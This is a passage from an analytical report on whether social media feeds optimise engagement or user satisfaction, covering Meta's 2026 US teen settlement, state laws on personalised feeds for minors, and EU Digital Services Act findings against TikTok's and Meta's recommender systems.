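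Critics reply that intentions matter little because a company will keep whatever makes money. The attorneys general of California and other states alleged that Meta built features that drive teenagers to compulsive use, harming their health, and misled the public about the risks. Meta denied this. Critics can also cite Mark Zuckerberg, who wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". He was explaining why Facebook would demote such posts, so the remark also supports the companies' case. It shows that Facebook's leaders knew of the gap between what people engage with and what they say they like, and were prepared to act on part of it.

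Both sides agree that engagement is weighted heavily. They disagree about what a company does when engagement and satisfaction conflict, so the useful evidence comes from those cases.

| Observation | If engagement is a tool | If the incentive decides | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| A change raises satisfaction but permanently lowers visits or viewing | The company keeps it | The company withdraws it | Facebook weakened its "bad for the world" demotion to protect sessions |
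| Survey predictions become more accurate | Their weight rises | Their weight rises only if retention or revenue does | No platform has published such a history |
| Someone presses "not interested" but keeps watching similar videos | The button wins | Viewing wins | X penalises predicted rejection heavily; European regulators say viewing wins at TikTok |
| Loyal users' sessions could be longer, with no effect on return | The company lengthens them only if users are more satisfied | The company lengthens them anyway | Nothing |

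The first row is the most informative. Its leaked evidence favours the critics, though it comes from one company and mostly from 2020. In the companies' favour, Facebook stopped rewarding predicted comments on political posts, and two other platforms at the workshop said they also treated political and health content differently. But politicians and journalists had been attacking platforms over these subjects, so a company that cared only about its business might have made the same changes.

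The dispute is partly about what "long-term value" means. If it means that people keep coming back, the companies' case and the critics' case predict the same decisions most of the time, and a company can sincerely believe it serves its users while rejecting every change that reduces visits. The two cases differ only if value includes something that people might want from a feed but not return for.

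### Verdicts and settlements in the United States

If a platform's incentives determine what its feed optimises, changing them should change the feed. Courts and regulators put more pressure on platforms in 2026 than in any earlier year, but so far none of their actions is known to have changed a ranking objective.

Mondaq's *Meta's $18 Billion Settlement* lists the American cases. A California jury held Meta and YouTube liable for designing platforms that harm young people. A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about safety and enabling child exploitation. The Pulse of NH's *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction case* (2026) reports that a New Mexico judge later added $567 million and ordered changes to the apps, and that Meta said it would appeal.

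The largest case ended on 26 August, eight days into a federal trial, when Meta settled with 51 attorneys general without admitting wrongdoing. The court entered the judgment the same day, and it took effect on the next business day, as PPC Land reports in *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*. Under the settlement, teenagers can use Facebook and Instagram for two hours a day, their accounts stop working between midnight and 6 a.m. unless a parent decides otherwise, and Meta hides the number of likes. Most of the terms last ten years, but the time limit and the night-time block last five unless other platforms join.

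The payments in Meta's teen social media settlement are a weak incentive to change its feed. *Meta Teen Social Media Settlement Brings Platform Overhaul and $17bn Penalty* (News Anyway, 2026) puts the guaranteed part at $12.1 billion or more over ten years, about $1.2 billion a year. *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives $12 billion as the most the European Union could fine Meta. The legal maximum is 6 percent of annual turnover, which implies a turnover of about $200 billion, so the guaranteed payments are about 0.6 percent of turnover each year. Meta also owes the same amount whether teenagers watch for ten minutes a day or two hours, so the payments give it no reason to change how the feed ranks videos.

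The time limit changes Meta's incentive only for teenagers who would otherwise watch for longer than it allows. If a teenager who would have watched for three hours now stops at two, Meta gains nothing by making the feed harder for her to leave after that. For a teenager who watches for 50 minutes, each additional minute is worth as much to Meta as before. In an interview for The Korea Times' *Time limits, midnight cutoff* (2026), Arturo Béjar, the former Meta director who testified at the trial, compared the limit to allowing two hours of cigarettes a day. He wanted Meta to address what it recommends to teenagers.

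Under the settlement, teenagers can switch to a chronological feed that is not personalised, and turn off autoplay. Parents can make either of these the default, according to EPIC, an American privacy organisation. Otherwise the engagement-based feed remains the default, and Meta does not have to change the algorithm, according to Mondaq. Few people are likely to switch. Research on Twitter in 2022 estimated that between 1 and 10 percent of users had opted out of its algorithmic feed.

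The states may have settled for a choice because they could not have won more. Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, reports that some observers thought even these terms would have been unconstitutional if a law or a court had imposed them. The First Amendment protects speech, and platforms argue that selecting and ordering posts is speech. An American government that tried to dictate a ranking formula's objective would face the same argument.

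### State laws on feeds for minors

California and New York have passed laws that restrict personalised feeds for minors whose parents have not consented. The laws define these "addictive feeds" broadly by whether a platform uses information about the user to select or rank posts. The definition doesn't depend on what the ranker maximises, so a platform would gain no legal advantage by switching from ranking by watch time to ranking entirely by predicted satisfaction.

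Meta is fighting California's law in court. It sued on its own behalf on 13 November 2025 (*Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2025), after a federal appeals court ruled that platforms must take part themselves in any challenge to how the restrictions apply to them. New York's law takes effect only after the state's attorney general issues final rules, and she had published a draft by September 2025. Even if platforms fully complied with both laws, they would take some minors off the ranked feed and leave its objective unchanged for everyone else.

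### European demands about ranking signals

The European Union has come closer to regulating the objective itself. Its Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. On 6 February 2026 the Commission, which enforces the act, preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breached it. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) names infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the "highly personalised recommender system". The Commission wanted TikTok to adapt its recommender and add effective breaks, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA*. TikTok called the findings "categorically false", as quoted in Stokel-Walker's *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026).

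In July the Commission reached similar preliminary conclusions about Facebook and Instagram. MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026) lists personalised recommendations among the features at issue. A spokesman said that by 3 September neither Meta nor TikTok had offered commitments that would let the Commission close its cases (Eunews, 2026). Members of the European Parliament had just complained that American courts were getting results faster.

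On 6 November the European Commission went further, in a preliminary finding about the "rabbit hole effect" of TikTok's For You feed. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* says that the more someone interacts with one type of video, the more of it the feed recommends, even if the subject is sadness or body image. The Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny* reports that the Commission suggested TikTok rely more on what users say they want and stop using viewing time as a signal for recommendations.

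The Commission believes that TikTok gives viewing time more weight than users' explicit requests to see less of something. This could happen even if each press of the "not interested" button had a large effect. Suppose that every weight-loss video a girl watches to the end adds one point to the system's estimate of her interest, and pressing the button subtracts five. If she watches twelve such videos in an evening and presses the button once, the estimate rises by seven. A stronger penalty might correct this, and ignoring how long she watched would too.

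Viewing time is difficult to remove from such a system. Even if TikTok left it out of the value function, it could still affect which candidates the system retrieves and which survey answers its models predict. If the company removed viewing time everywhere, it would know little about people who watch without ever pressing a button, and their feeds would probably worsen most. Companies came to rely on behaviour because they had too few explicit answers, and the Commission's remedy faces the same shortage.

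TikTok rejects the finding as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*, and it can reply before the Commission decides. If the final decision goes against TikTok, it could be fined up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover. TikTok already surveys its users to compare groups in A/B tests, so it could stop using viewing time as a ranking signal for a random group and see whether those users like their videos more and come back less often. The results would be better evidence about the conflict between satisfaction and engagement than anything a platform has published.
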